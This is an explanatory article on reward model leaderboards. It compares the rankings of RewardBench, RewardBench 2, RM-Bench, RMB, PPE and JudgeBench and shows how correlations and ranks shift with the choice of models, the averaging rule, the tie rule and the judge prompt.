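# How stable are reward model leaderboards? Rank changes across benchmarks, subsets and scoring rules

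## What reward model leaderboards measure and how they rank

A reward model scores a language model's responses. Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train another model, the policy, to write responses that score higher, often with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). In best-of-N sampling, they leave the policy unchanged, generate N responses to the same prompt and keep the one with the highest score.

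The obvious way to compare reward models is to train a policy with each one and see which policy turns out best. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call this the gold standard, but prohibitively expensive. Most comparisons instead use responses whose relative quality is already known, and rank reward models by how often they score the better response higher. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the first widely used leaderboard of this kind, RewardBench, in March 2024. Starling-RM-34B was first in Ai2's *RewardBench* announcement, but fifth when Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) listed the top twenty open models in *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*.

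### From scores to preferences

Reward models learn from preference pairs: a prompt with two responses, one labelled better (chosen) and one worse (rejected). The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. If the reward model gives response A the score a and response B the score b, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a)).

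Training adjusts the model to maximize the probability of the choices in the data. The loss for each pair is log(1 + exp(rejected score − chosen score)), which shrinks as the chosen score rises relative to the rejected score.

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that a reward model, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, gave to three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A correct description scored 4.48, and the same description with one word changed to make it false scored 4.47. A longer description that confuses superposition with entanglement scored 4.66. Treated as Bradley–Terry scores, 4.48 and 4.66 imply a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(0.18)), or about 46%, that a person would prefer the correct description to the longer one.

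This formula uses only the difference between two scores, so a score of 4.48 means nothing by itself. Most benchmarks ignore even the size of the difference. The correct description's 0.01 lead over its one-word corruption counts as a full win, just as a lead of 5 would.

A judge is a general language model prompted to rate or compare responses. A judge trained for this task is also called a generative reward model. Judges are slow because they usually write out some reasoning before their verdict. *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* (Wang, 2025) describes conventional reward models as the only class fast enough for common use in reinforcement learning. Leaderboards nonetheless rank judges and conventional reward models in one list.

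### How a benchmark scores one item

In the simplest design, each item is a preference pair, and the reward model gets the point if it scores the chosen response higher. Random scoring would earn 50%. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) instead uses four responses, one of them correct, and the model gets the point only if it scores the correct response higher than the other three. Random scoring would then earn 25%, which leaves more room between chance and a good model's score.

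Neither kind of accuracy can be calculated from the other, because how far a model's accuracy falls as the number of rivals grows depends on how its errors cluster. The three comparisons within an item aren't independent, because they share the same chosen response, and a lucky high score for it wins all three. If they were independent, random scores would win all three only 12.5% of the time. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) scored models both ways on helpfulness. GPT-4o got 81.5% on pairs and 63.9% when it had to place one response above several others, while Qwen2-72B-Instruct got 81.0% and 64.5%. The two models swap places, but the margins are too small to draw conclusions from.

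The order in which a judge sees two responses can affect its verdict, so *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) shows each judge every pair in both orders and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. Under this rule, a judge that guessed at random each time would score 25%, and one that always picked the first response would score 0%. A reward model that scores each response separately gives the same verdict in either order, so its chance level stays at 50%, and its score is not quite comparable with a judge's.

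### The benchmarks

Six benchmarks recur in research on leaderboard stability. They differ a good deal in size, but where the worse response comes from matters more.

Lambert and colleagues built RewardBench largely from existing test sets. In some of its pairs, a strong model wrote the chosen response and a much weaker one wrote the rejected response. One subset, for example, pairs responses from GPT-4 Turbo with responses from Alpaca, a small early model. Liu and colleagues object that a reward model can succeed on such pairs by recognising the stronger model's style. For most items in RM-Bench, they therefore had GPT-4o write both responses, with an error in the rejected one. Each response comes in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. Pairing each chosen version with each rejected version gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers comparisons where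 the chosen response has the more elaborate style, "Normal" covers those where the styles match, and "Hard" covers those where the rejected response has the more elaborate style.

JudgeBench and the Correctness half of Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark by Frick and colleagues, also take both responses from one model. Their questions have checkable answers, and the wrong responses are mistakes the model made without being asked to. Both benchmarks exclude questions that the model always got right or always got wrong.

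The Preference half of PPE takes its labels from votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare responses from two anonymous models, so it has no correct answers. RMB's labels come from GPT-4, which rated responses from 14 language models on a five-point scale. When Zhou and colleagues had people relabel a sample, GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. The top scorer on the helpfulness pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reaches 83.8%, so a further gain may well reflect agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

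| Benchmark | Authors and date | Size | Prompts | Labels | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Lambert and colleagues, March 2024 | 2,985 pairs | Mostly existing test sets | From those sets, with human checks | Pairwise accuracy |
| RM-Bench | Liu and colleagues, October 2024 | 1,327 prompts, nine comparisons each | Existing test sets | Human checks, unit tests, reference answers | Pairwise accuracy (Easy, Normal, Hard) |
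| RMB | Zhou and colleagues, October 2024 | 3,197 prompts, over 18,000 pairs | Real users, mainly from the WildChat corpus | GPT-4 ratings | Pairwise and best-of-N accuracy |
| PPE Preference | Frick and colleagues, October 2024 | 16,038 pairs | Chatbot Arena users | Votes of 6,120 people | Accuracy; agreement with the human ranking of 20 language models |
| PPE Correctness | Frick and colleagues, October 2024 | 2,555 prompts, 32 responses each | Five existing test sets | Automatic checks | Pairwise accuracy; quality of the response picked from up to 32 |
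| JudgeBench | Tan and colleagues, October 2024 | 350 pairs | MMLU-Pro, LiveBench, LiveCodeBench | Automatic checks | Accuracy over both orders |
| RewardBench 2 | Malik and colleagues, June 2025 | 1,865 prompts | About 70% unreleased prompts from real users | Different for each domain | Best-of-four accuracy, plus a score for ties |

### RewardBench 2 and its leaders

RewardBench 2 has six domains:

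- Factuality (475 prompts) tests whether a model notices false statements. Two language models labelled the responses, and Malik and colleagues kept a label only where both agreed.
- Precise instruction following (160) has constraints such as answering without the letter "u", which a program can check.
- Math (183) runs from school geometry to college calculus, and the team checked every item by hand.
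- Safety (450) is about when to comply with a request and when to refuse.
- Focus (495) sets a relevant response against three that answer a slightly different question.
- Ties (102) has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow.

Ties has its own scoring rule. A model does well if every right answer scores above every wrong one and the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right answers. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains, so one item in Ties affects it nearly five times as much as one item in Focus.

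The fullest published ranking is in the paper by Malik and colleagues. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B leads with 84.1, ahead of two judges from Contextual AI, LMUnit-qwen2.5-72b (82.1) and LMUnit-llama3.1-70b (80.5), then PGRM from Databricks (80.0) and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5). The leader has eight billion parameters, far fewer than either LMUnit model. A June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM* (2026) still lists the Skywork model at 84.1, the highest score among the conventional reward models it includes. The general-purpose judges in the full ranking date from 2025, so it doesn't show how the strongest language models of late 2026 would place.

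Scores have risen more on RM-Bench. The best average that Liu and colleagues measured in October 2024 was 70.1%, by a Skywork model. *Patterning in Practice* (September 2026) reports 96.0 for a version of the same model.

Published ranks on RewardBench 2 have sometimes differed for models with the same name. In June 2025 Wang found Gemini 2.5 Flash first on the leaderboard, with a math score of 81.1, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro twenty-third, with 53.4. In the ranking by Malik and colleagues, Pro is fifth, with a math score of 89.8, and Flash is seventh. Either the test procedure or the model behind the name changed, since better math ability is unlikely to explain a 36-point jump. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each judge, one to pick the best of four responses and one to rate each response alone, and they report whichever worked better.

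The items scored under the name RewardBench 2 also vary. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) dropped Ties because it did not suit the paper's set-up, which left 1,763 items, and then set aside 500 of those for developing its method. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* entry, which has item-level results for 188 models, contains 1,824 items.

### Measuring how far two rankings agree

A rank reversal occurs when two models stand in one order under one evaluation design and in the opposite order under another. Take four invented models and two invented benchmarks:

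| Model | Score on X | Rank on X | Score on Y | Rank on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 1 | 84 | 1 |
| B | 80 | 2 | 70 | 3 |
| C | 78 | 3 | 74 | 2 |
| D | 60 | 4 | 52 | 4 |

B and C have swapped places. Researchers summarise such a comparison with one of three numbers, each ranging from −1 (perfect disagreement) to 1 (perfect agreement).

Pearson's r uses the scores themselves. The numerator is the sum, across models, of each model's deviation from the average on X times its deviation from the average on Y. The denominator is the square root of the product of the two sums of squared deviations. Here r is 492 / √(468 × 536), or 0.98.

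Spearman's rho is calculated from the models' ranks, not their scores. With no ties, it equals 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and S is the sum of the squared differences in rank. B and C each moved one place, so S is 2 and rho is 1 − 12/60 = 0.80.

Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same models. It is the number of pairs of models that keep their order minus the number that reverse, divided by the total number of pairs. Four models make six pairs, so if five keep their order and one reverses, tau is (5 − 1) / 6, or 0.67.

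The same swap thus gives a correlation of 0.98, 0.80 or 0.67, depending on the coefficient. Pearson's r is highest because D is far behind on both benchmarks and A far ahead, and that wide spread outweighs the small disagreement in the middle. The same effect may have raised the Pearson correlations of 0.89 to 0.97 that Malik and colleagues found between RewardBench 2 and other benchmarks, since they used 17 of their own reward models, picked to cover a range of scores.

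None of these measures gives special weight to first place. If A and B had swapped places instead of B and C, rho and tau would be the same, but the leaderboard would have a new winner, which is the change that matters to someone who only wants to download the best model.

### Three reasons for a changed rank

The first reason is chance. A benchmark is a sample of the prompts its makers could have used, and another sample would have favoured other models. JudgeBench has 42 coding pairs, so one verdict changes a judge's coding score by 2.4 points. Across all 350 pairs, a judge with a true accuracy of 70% has a standard error of about 2.4 points.

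A ranking can also change because the second design measures a different quantity. In the table in *Patterning in Practice*, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 scores higher than Internlm2-20b-reward on the Easy comparisons of RM-Bench (88.9 to 79.4) but lower on the Hard ones (42.1 to 62.8). Both sets of comparisons use the same prompts. Neither ranking is mistaken, because the Easy score mostly reflects how well a model does when style favours the right answer, and the Hard score how well it does when style favours the wrong one.

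The third reason is training aimed at the test. Developers can choose training data that resembles a public benchmark, or keep whichever version of a model scores best on it. Test items can also end up in the training data (contamination). Wang recalls that before RewardBench, people tested reward models on held-out portions of popular training sets, and the surest way to score high was to overfit to the matching training portion. A model that rises this way is better at the test, but not necessarily at anything else.

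The following sections sort the evidence by these three reasons, because each produces a different pattern. Reversals due to chance become rarer as the number of items grows, while those that occur because the benchmarks measure different quantities remain however many items there are. An advantage from training aimed at the test also persists with more items of the same kind, but it should shrink on new items that test the same ability in another form. Two benchmarks by different teams usually differ in all three respects, so a disagreement between them isn't enough to identify the reason.

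## Comparing the same models on several benchmarks

The most direct way to check a leaderboard is to score the same reward models on other benchmarks and see whether their order holds. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this with 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They work at Skywork AI, which builds reward models, and are not the group behind RM-Bench. Overall, models with higher RewardBench scores tended to do better on newer benchmarks too. But among models scoring from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench, a higher score may come with a higher, lower or unchanged average on the newer benchmarks.

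The table below takes seven models from their full results. The last column averages the six newer benchmarks.

| Model | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Six newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-RM-34B | 80.8 | 45.5 | 62.8 | 57.5 | 72.0 | 67.1 | 63.8 | 61.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1 | 84.7 | 62.9 | 63.1 | 61.1 | 70.2 | 70.5 | 59.9 | 64.6 |
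| GPT-4o (judge) | 86.7 | 64.9 | 67.7 | 67.1 | 73.8 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 67.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | 93.1 | 71.8 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 64.7 | 62.9 | 65.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 94.3 | 75.3 | 63.6 | 61.9 | 69.4 | 67.6 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 94.4 | 76.7 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 53.4 | 65.9 | 57.5 | 60.1 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 95.1 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 64.4 | 70.5 | 75.4 | 70.2 | 70.2 |

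The 8B Skywork model beats FsfairX by 8.4 points on RewardBench but by only half a point on the newer benchmarks. QRM-Gemma-2-27B beats FsfairX by 9.7 points on RewardBench but trails it by 4.5 points on the newer benchmarks. INF-ORM scores higher than FsfairX on both RewardBench and the newer benchmarks, but it is also much larger, with 70 billion parameters.

### Which models change places

GPT-4o and Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 make a clear reversal. The Skywork model wins on RewardBench by 94.3 to 86.7, and GPT-4o wins on RMB by 73.8 to 69.4. With thousands of pairs in each benchmark, luck is an unlikely explanation for gaps of that size. Over all seven benchmarks, GPT-4o is ahead on four and behind on three. (One of the three is JudgeBench, whose both-orders rule puts judges at a disadvantage.)

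GPT-4 produced RMB's labels, and in *Reward Model Evaluation in June 2025* Wang argued that this favours GPT-4o and any model trained on GPT-4's labels. Wang's example was Starling-RM-34B, which was trained on such labels. Its rankings are consistent with this argument. Among the 24 conventional reward models in the full results that predate the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, Starling is first on RMB and last on RewardBench.

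But agreement with GPT-4 can't fully explain why GPT-4o and Starling do well. GPT-4o also beats the Skywork model on PPE Preference, where the labels are people's votes, and on PPE Correctness, where programs check the answers. Starling is sixth of the 24 on PPE Preference.

The top of the list is more stable than these examples suggest. Among the same 24 models, INF-ORM is first or joint first on five of the seven benchmarks, second on RMB, and 0.2 points behind first place on RewardBench 2. Choosing the best of these models from RewardBench alone would therefore have been defensible in mid-2025. RewardBench would have been much less useful to someone who couldn't run a 70-billion-parameter model and had to choose from further down the list.

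### Which benchmarks agree

Liu and colleagues also published a figure of the correlations between benchmarks. *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead* (Wang, 2025) highlights the correlation of 0.03 between PPE Preference and RewardBench 2. The correlation calculated from the scores of the 24 conventional models is 0.04. On that evidence, a model's RewardBench 2 score does not indicate how well it predicts people's votes.

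That number depends heavily on one model, however. QRM-Gemma-2-27B is joint first of the 24 on RewardBench 2 and last on PPE Preference, RMB and JudgeBench. Its 52.3 on PPE Preference is close to guessing, which is odd for a model that does so well elsewhere, and a mistake in running it could produce the same pattern. It seems safest to calculate the correlations both ways:

| Pair of benchmarks | Pearson's r, all 24 models | Without QRM-Gemma-2-27B |
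|---|---|---|
| RewardBench and RewardBench 2 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| PPE Preference and RMB | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| RewardBench 2 and RMB | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference | 0.04 | 0.31 |

The correlation of 0.31 isn't robust either. It drops to 0.07 if the smallest model, internlm2-1_8b-reward, is also removed, because that model is near the bottom on both benchmarks.

These changes affect the pattern across the four rows less than they affect any single value. The two RewardBenches rank the models similarly, and so do the two benchmarks whose labels record the preferences of Chatbot Arena voters or GPT-4. Agreement between the two pairs is weak. Noise alone would give no reason to expect this grouping, so the two pairs seem to measure partly different things. However, many of the 24 models share a base model or training data, so they are not independent cases.

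Wang used the 0.03 to cast doubt on the new Skywork models, which lead on all seven benchmarks: how could one model top two benchmarks that have nothing to do with each other? The argument is weaker than it sounds. A correlation describes the models that went into it, and a low one doesn't stop a new model from being good at both tasks. Adding the eight Skywork-Reward-V2 models to the 24 raises the correlation between RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference from 0.04 to 0.48. Among those eight alone it is 0.93. They share a training recipe and differ mostly in size and base model, so a better one tends to be better at everything. (Whether their scores come partly from fitting the benchmarks is a separate question, and Wang had other grounds for raising it.)

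### Why the RewardBench 2 paper found high correlations

A month earlier, Malik and colleagues found what looks like the opposite. Their Pearson correlations among RewardBench 2, RewardBench, RM-Bench and the two halves of PPE were all between 0.89 and 0.98. The lowest was between RewardBench 2 and PPE Preference, and the Skywork figure shows 0.03 for the same pair.

Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models for the comparison and deliberately made three of them bad by swapping the chosen and rejected labels in the training data, so that the models learned to prefer worse responses. These three scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on RewardBench 2, where random guessing scores 25. The other 14 scored between 49.8 and 72.6.

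Deliberately bad models are useful as controls, but they have a large effect on a correlation. The averages for the 17 models are 56.6 on RewardBench 2 and 60.0 on PPE Preference. The worst model scored 6.1 and 36.2, so its term in the numerator of Pearson's r is

(6.1 − 56.6) × (36.2 − 60.0) ≈ 1,202.

The numerator for all 17 models is 1,754, so this one model supplies 69% of it. The whole calculation is

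r = 1,754 / √(5,256 × 743) = 0.89,

where 5,256 and 743 are the sums of squared deviations on the two benchmarks.

Without the three reversed models, the averages become 63.8 and 62.2, and the same calculation for the remaining 14 gives

r = 50.1 / √(567.6 × 20.75) = 0.46.

The numerator is now a thirty-fifth of its former size. Another model that matters a good deal was trained on ordinary labels, but with a high learning rate and three passes through the data, and it ranked last of the 14 on both benchmarks.

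| Models included | Numerator | Squares, RewardBench 2 | Squares, PPE Preference | Pearson's r | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 17 | 1,754 | 5,256 | 743 | 0.89 | 0.56 |
| Without the three reversed models | 50.1 | 567.6 | 20.75 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Also without the next weakest | 9.4 | 357.8 | 12.9 | 0.14 | 0.23 |

Because a leaderboard is a list of ranks, the rank correlation in the last column matters here. Even with all 17 models, it is only 0.56, since ranks ignore how far behind the worst model is. The 0.89 reflects that gap and does not measure how well the two benchmarks agree on the order.

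These smaller values are all imprecise. For 14 models, the usual 95% confidence interval around 0.46 runs from about −0.09 to 0.80, so we can't conclude that the true correlation is 0.46. But the calculation does show that the 0.89 comes mostly from models nobody would consider using.

Removing the three reversed models weakens the correlations with the other benchmarks less. RewardBench 2's correlation falls from 0.97 to 0.90 with RewardBench, from 0.95 to 0.81 with PPE Correctness, and from 0.96 to 0.78 with RM-Bench. These correlations are still substantial, and they fit the Skywork results, where the two RewardBenches also agree and PPE Preference differs from the others.

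Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlate less for other developers' models than for their own, and suggested that developers may have tuned their models to the first version. The range of models compared could also explain much of the difference. The correlation is 0.97 for the 17 models in their table and 0.87 for the 24 in the Skywork results, but without the reversed models, the figures are 0.90 and 0.87. They based their suggestion on a larger set of their own models than these 17, so this comparison doesn't refute it, but it does weaken the case for treating a lower correlation as evidence of overfitting.

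The right set of models to compare depends on the purpose. A wide range of quality is appropriate for testing whether a benchmark can catch a reward model that has gone badly wrong. Four of the five benchmarks put all three reversed models at the bottom, but PPE Preference gave one of them 62.2, the average of the 14 ordinary models. For a developer choosing among the top ten, the correlation among good models is the relevant one because the choices span a narrow range.

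### Comparisons from 2026

The range of models also matters when interpreting *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), which tests reward models on safety, moral norms, ethical reasoning and social stereotypes. Across 24 models, ranging from below chance to the top of the leaderboard, RewardBench scores correlate at 0.80 with accuracy on the tests that have right answers. For the five strong models examined closely, RewardBench's order matches none of the three accuracy rankings. Spearman's rho between RewardBench and accuracy works out at 0.80 for safety, about −0.2 for moral norms and −0.70 for ethical reasoning.

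INF-ORM ranks first of the five models on RewardBench and last on the ethics test, but much of its failure on the ethics test comes from the wording of the prompt, which makes the −0.70 less alarming. On one set of everyday moral judgements, it scored 39.4% when the prompt was a fixed question and 99.6% when the prompt specified what to look for. Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn against treating differences on the two affected subsets as differences in ethical judgement.

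The stereotype results are harder to dismiss because they come from one dataset that poses its items in one way. Models with higher RewardBench scores more often avoided stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not about gender (−0.37). With 24 models, −0.37 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it isn't enough to conclude that higher-scoring models are more sexist. But the choice of models can't explain the gap between 0.56 and −0.37, because both correlations use the same models.

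Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, tested whether reward models can tell which response suits a particular user. One response in each pair meets that user's stated wishes, and the other deliberately ignores them. Here internlm2-7b-reward beats Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B in two of three domains:

| Model | Art and entertainment (767 pairs) | Lifestyle (989) | Society and culture (1,074) | All pairs | RewardBench 2 |
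|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| internlm2-7b-reward | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 | 71.4 | 53.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 67.0 | 71.9 | 68.8 | 84.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B | 62.1 | 70.8 | 67.9 | 67.3 | 64.3 |

A 31-point lead on RewardBench 2 becomes a deficit of nearly three points here. The two Skywork models are 20 points apart on RewardBench 2 but less than two points apart here.

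Ma and colleagues gave these models no information about the user. They found that adding a user's history made conventional reward models perform worse, since they hadn't been trained to use it. The models therefore had only the question to indicate what the user might want. They still scored above 50%, probably because a response that meets one person's wishes is often better in general. Human raters also gave the rejected responses lower marks for helpfulness. The reversal is real, but it is hard to say what internlm2-7b-reward is better at, and it is probably not understanding individual users.

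The largest reshuffle comes from Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*. They compared ten reward models only on the response pairs that divided them most:

1. They took 1,000 prompts and collected five responses to each from a pool of 20 language models.
2. Every reward model scored every response, and the team rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1.
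3. For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, they picked the ten response pairs on which the two models' preferences differed most, which makes 450 comparisons.
4. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better response in each. A reward model won a point if it agreed with Claude and its opponent did not.
5. A Bradley–Terry model turned the wins into a ranking.

Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B came first, agreeing with Claude on 91.6% of its comparisons. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, came last with 24.9%. Eight of the ten models also have RewardBench 2 scores in the Skywork results, and Spearman's rho between their two rankings is −0.29.

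The 24.9% means only that the model tends to be wrong in its sharpest disagreements with the other nine models, not that it is worse than a coin toss. When two models disagree, one of them has to be wrong, so the ten agreement rates must average about 50% however good the models are. One extreme score can also squeeze the rest of a model's scores together when the team rescales them, which changes which comparisons the method selects.

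A difference in preferences between Claude and the reward models seems a more plausible explanation than chance or careless judging. The ranking barely changed over five runs with fresh prompts, and Claude agreed with the majority of three human judges on 94.5% of 200 pairs. In several of the published examples, one reward model prefers a shorter answer while Claude prefers a fuller one. The three Skywork-Reward-V2 models, which finished seventh, ninth and tenth, share training data, so a common preference for shorter answers might have lowered all three rankings.

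### What a correlation leaves open

Luo and colleagues argue that fixed benchmarks overestimate some models, so they take the difference between their ranking and RewardBench 2's as support for their method. But anyone who trusts RewardBench 2 could take the same difference as evidence against the method. The correlation between the two rankings can't show which benchmark is at fault, or whether both are sound and test different abilities.

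High agreement between two benchmarks also doesn't show that they are right, because they may share a mistake. RM-Bench and RewardBench correlate at 0.98 in the table by Malik and colleagues, but their prompts come from the same pool, so a weakness in those prompts would affect both.

To find out which ranking is right for a given purpose, one has to use the reward models for that purpose and look at the results. RMB and RewardBench 2 differ in their prompts, response writers, label sources and scoring rules, and any of these could have put Starling at the top of one ranking and near the bottom of the other. Finding the cause would require changing one of them at a time.

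## Recalculating one benchmark under other subsets and scoring rules

The scoring rule is the easiest part of a benchmark to change by itself, because the models don't have to be run again. The published scores for each subset are often enough to recalculate the ranking. If the prompts, responses and verdicts stay the same, any change in rank comes from the scoring rule.

### Two ways to average

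A macro-average is the plain average of the subset scores, so every subset counts equally. A micro-average pools all the items, so larger subsets count for more. RewardBench 2 uses a macro-average of its six domain scores.

In the ranking by Malik and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro is fifth and Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B is sixth. Gemini is a judge and the Skywork model is a conventional reward model, and they are good at different things:

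| Domain | Prompts | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Gemini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 75.5 | 79.9 | −4.4 |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 61.9 | 50.0 | +11.9 |
| Math | 183 | 89.8 | 77.0 | +12.8 |
| Safety | 450 | 88.1 | 94.0 | −5.9 |
| Focus | 495 | 80.5 | 96.4 | −15.9 |
| Ties | 102 | 81.1 | 72.9 | +8.2 |

The last column adds up to 6.7, and dividing by six gives Gemini's lead on the macro-average, 1.1 points. Weighting by item count instead means multiplying each score by the number of prompts in its domain, adding up the results and dividing by the total number of prompts, 1,865. That gives 80.4 for Gemini (149,965 / 1,865) and 84.4 for the Skywork model (157,497 / 1,865).

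| Scoring rule | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-average, six domains | 79.5 | 78.4 | Gemini by 1.1 |
| Macro-average without Ties | 79.2 | 79.5 | Skywork by 0.3 |
| Weighted by item count, six domains | 80.4 | 84.4 | Skywork by 4.0 |
| Weighted by item count, without Ties | 80.4 | 85.1 | Skywork by 4.7 |

Gemini wins the three smallest domains, which hold 24% of the prompts but make up half of the macro-average. If the domains within each group of three are weighted equally, Gemini is ahead whenever its three carry more than about 44% of the total weight.

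The Ties score is not a plain accuracy, so multiplying it by 102 doesn't give the number of correct items, and only the last row of the table is strictly a micro-average. Leaving Ties out, as *Beyond Rubrics* did, is reasonable. It reverses the order here, though the resulting lead of 0.3 is too small to mean much. Dropping Math or Precise instruction following would also put the Skywork model ahead, by about a point.

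Weighting by item count moves some of the 21 models in the published table much more than others. The top three keep their places. Gemini 2.5 Pro drops from fifth to fourteenth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from seventh to twentieth, while Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B climbs from sixteenth to eighth. Spearman's rho between the two rankings is 0.72, or 0.89 without the two Gemini models. They have the highest Math scores of the 21 and the lowest Focus scores, so their ranks depend unusually strongly on the weights.

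There is no strong reason to prefer either set of weights. The item counts partly reflect how many prompts survived filtering. In Factuality, for example, Malik and colleagues discarded about 30% of the items because two language models disagreed about which response was accurate. That is a good reason to discard an item, but it is unrelated to how important factuality is. Weighting domains equally makes the average depend on how the designers divided the benchmark. If they had split Focus into two domains and each model had scored the same on both halves, the Skywork model would lead the macro-average by 1.3 points.

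### The same problem on JudgeBench

JudgeBench's official score is a micro-average over 350 pairs. In the *Skywork-Reward-V2* paper, however, Liu and colleagues reported macro-averages, as Wang noticed in *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*. The difference decides whether their best model beats o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, at its high effort setting:

| Model | Macro-average | Micro-average | Coding (42 pairs) | Math (56) | Reasoning (98) | Knowledge (154) |
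|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M | 83.4 | 81.7 | 85.7 | 89.3 | 78.6 | 79.9 |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.2 | 80.9 | 100 | 87.5 | 89.8 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 | 78.6 | 78.6 | 89.3 | 75.5 | 76.6 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 81.9 | 76.6 | 92.9 | 85.7 | 86.7 | 62.3 |

Wang ran the 40M model and got a micro-average of about 82%, which agrees with the 81.7% calculated from the subset scores. In both comparisons, the Skywork model is behind on the macro-average and ahead on the micro-average. The official rule would have put Skywork's own model first, so the choice of the macro-average did not favor Skywork.

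The lead on the micro-average is 286 correct pairs to 283, which is well within chance. Much of the larger macro-average gap comes from the 42 coding pairs, of which the 40M model got six wrong and o3-mini (high) got none wrong. Those six pairs change the macro-average by 3.6 points and the micro-average by 1.7.

The size of the knowledge subset was also a design choice. Tan and colleagues took 11 pairs from each of 14 academic disciplines, which makes 154. To check whether that was enough, they enlarged the subset to 770 pairs and tested six judges on it. The judges kept the same order within the subset. But if the larger subset had replaced the original in the benchmark, knowledge would have made up 80% of all pairs instead of 44%, and the overall order would have changed:

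| Judge | Micro-average, 154 knowledge pairs | Micro-average, 770 knowledge pairs | Macro-average, 770 knowledge pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6 | 49.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 52.3 | 52.7 | 53.7 |

A good argument for macro-averages is that collecting more data on one subject shouldn't make that subject more important. But small subsets are noisy, and a macro-average gives that noise more weight.

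### Prompts and tied ratings

A benchmark's designers have to decide what to ask a judge. Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on RewardBench 2. One asked for the best of the four responses, and the other showed one response at a time and asked for a score from 1 to 10.

Malik and colleagues found that judges rating four responses on a ten-point scale tended to give several of them the same score. If the correct response shares the top rating with one other, the judge gets half a point. A three-way tie gets 0.33 and a four-way tie 0.25. These are the average scores the judge would get by choosing randomly among the tied responses, so a judge that rates everything 7 scores 25%, the same as random guessing.

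Other rules for ties would give quite different scores. Suppose a judge rates the correct response highest on 60% of items, ties it with one other response on 20%, and rates it below another response on the remaining 20%. The judge scores 70 under the RewardBench 2 rule, 60 if ties count as wrong, and 80 if they count as right. The choice of rule hardly affects a conventional reward model, which rarely gives two responses exactly the same score.

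The two prompts can also lead to different verdicts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) describes a "pairwise–pointwise gap", where a judge chooses decisively between two responses but gives them almost equal ratings separately. Such a judge should do better when it sees the responses together, but then their order can influence the verdict. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports an order effect for whole lists of responses, which was largest when the prompt asked for the ranked list directly.

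Malik and colleagues reported the better of the two results for each judge, reasoning that nobody has settled how best to prompt one. That seems fair to the judges, which might otherwise lose points to a bad prompt, but less fair to the conventional reward models, which get only one attempt. Even if the two prompts were equally good, the higher of two noisy scores would on average be slightly too high. The table gives only the better result, so readers can't recalculate the ranking with the same prompt for every judge.

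A model's score on JudgeBench can change with the prompt. GPT-4o scored 50.9 when Tan and colleagues used a short prompt that asked only which response was better, and 56.6 with a longer one that had it write its own answer first. Mistral-7B did badly with both prompts but in different ways. It picked the first response in 624 of 700 verdicts with the short prompt, and declared a tie in 618 with the long one. JudgeBench counts two ties on the same pair as an error, so Mistral-7B scored only 6.6 with the long prompt. With half a point for each tied verdict, it would have scored between 44 and 56.

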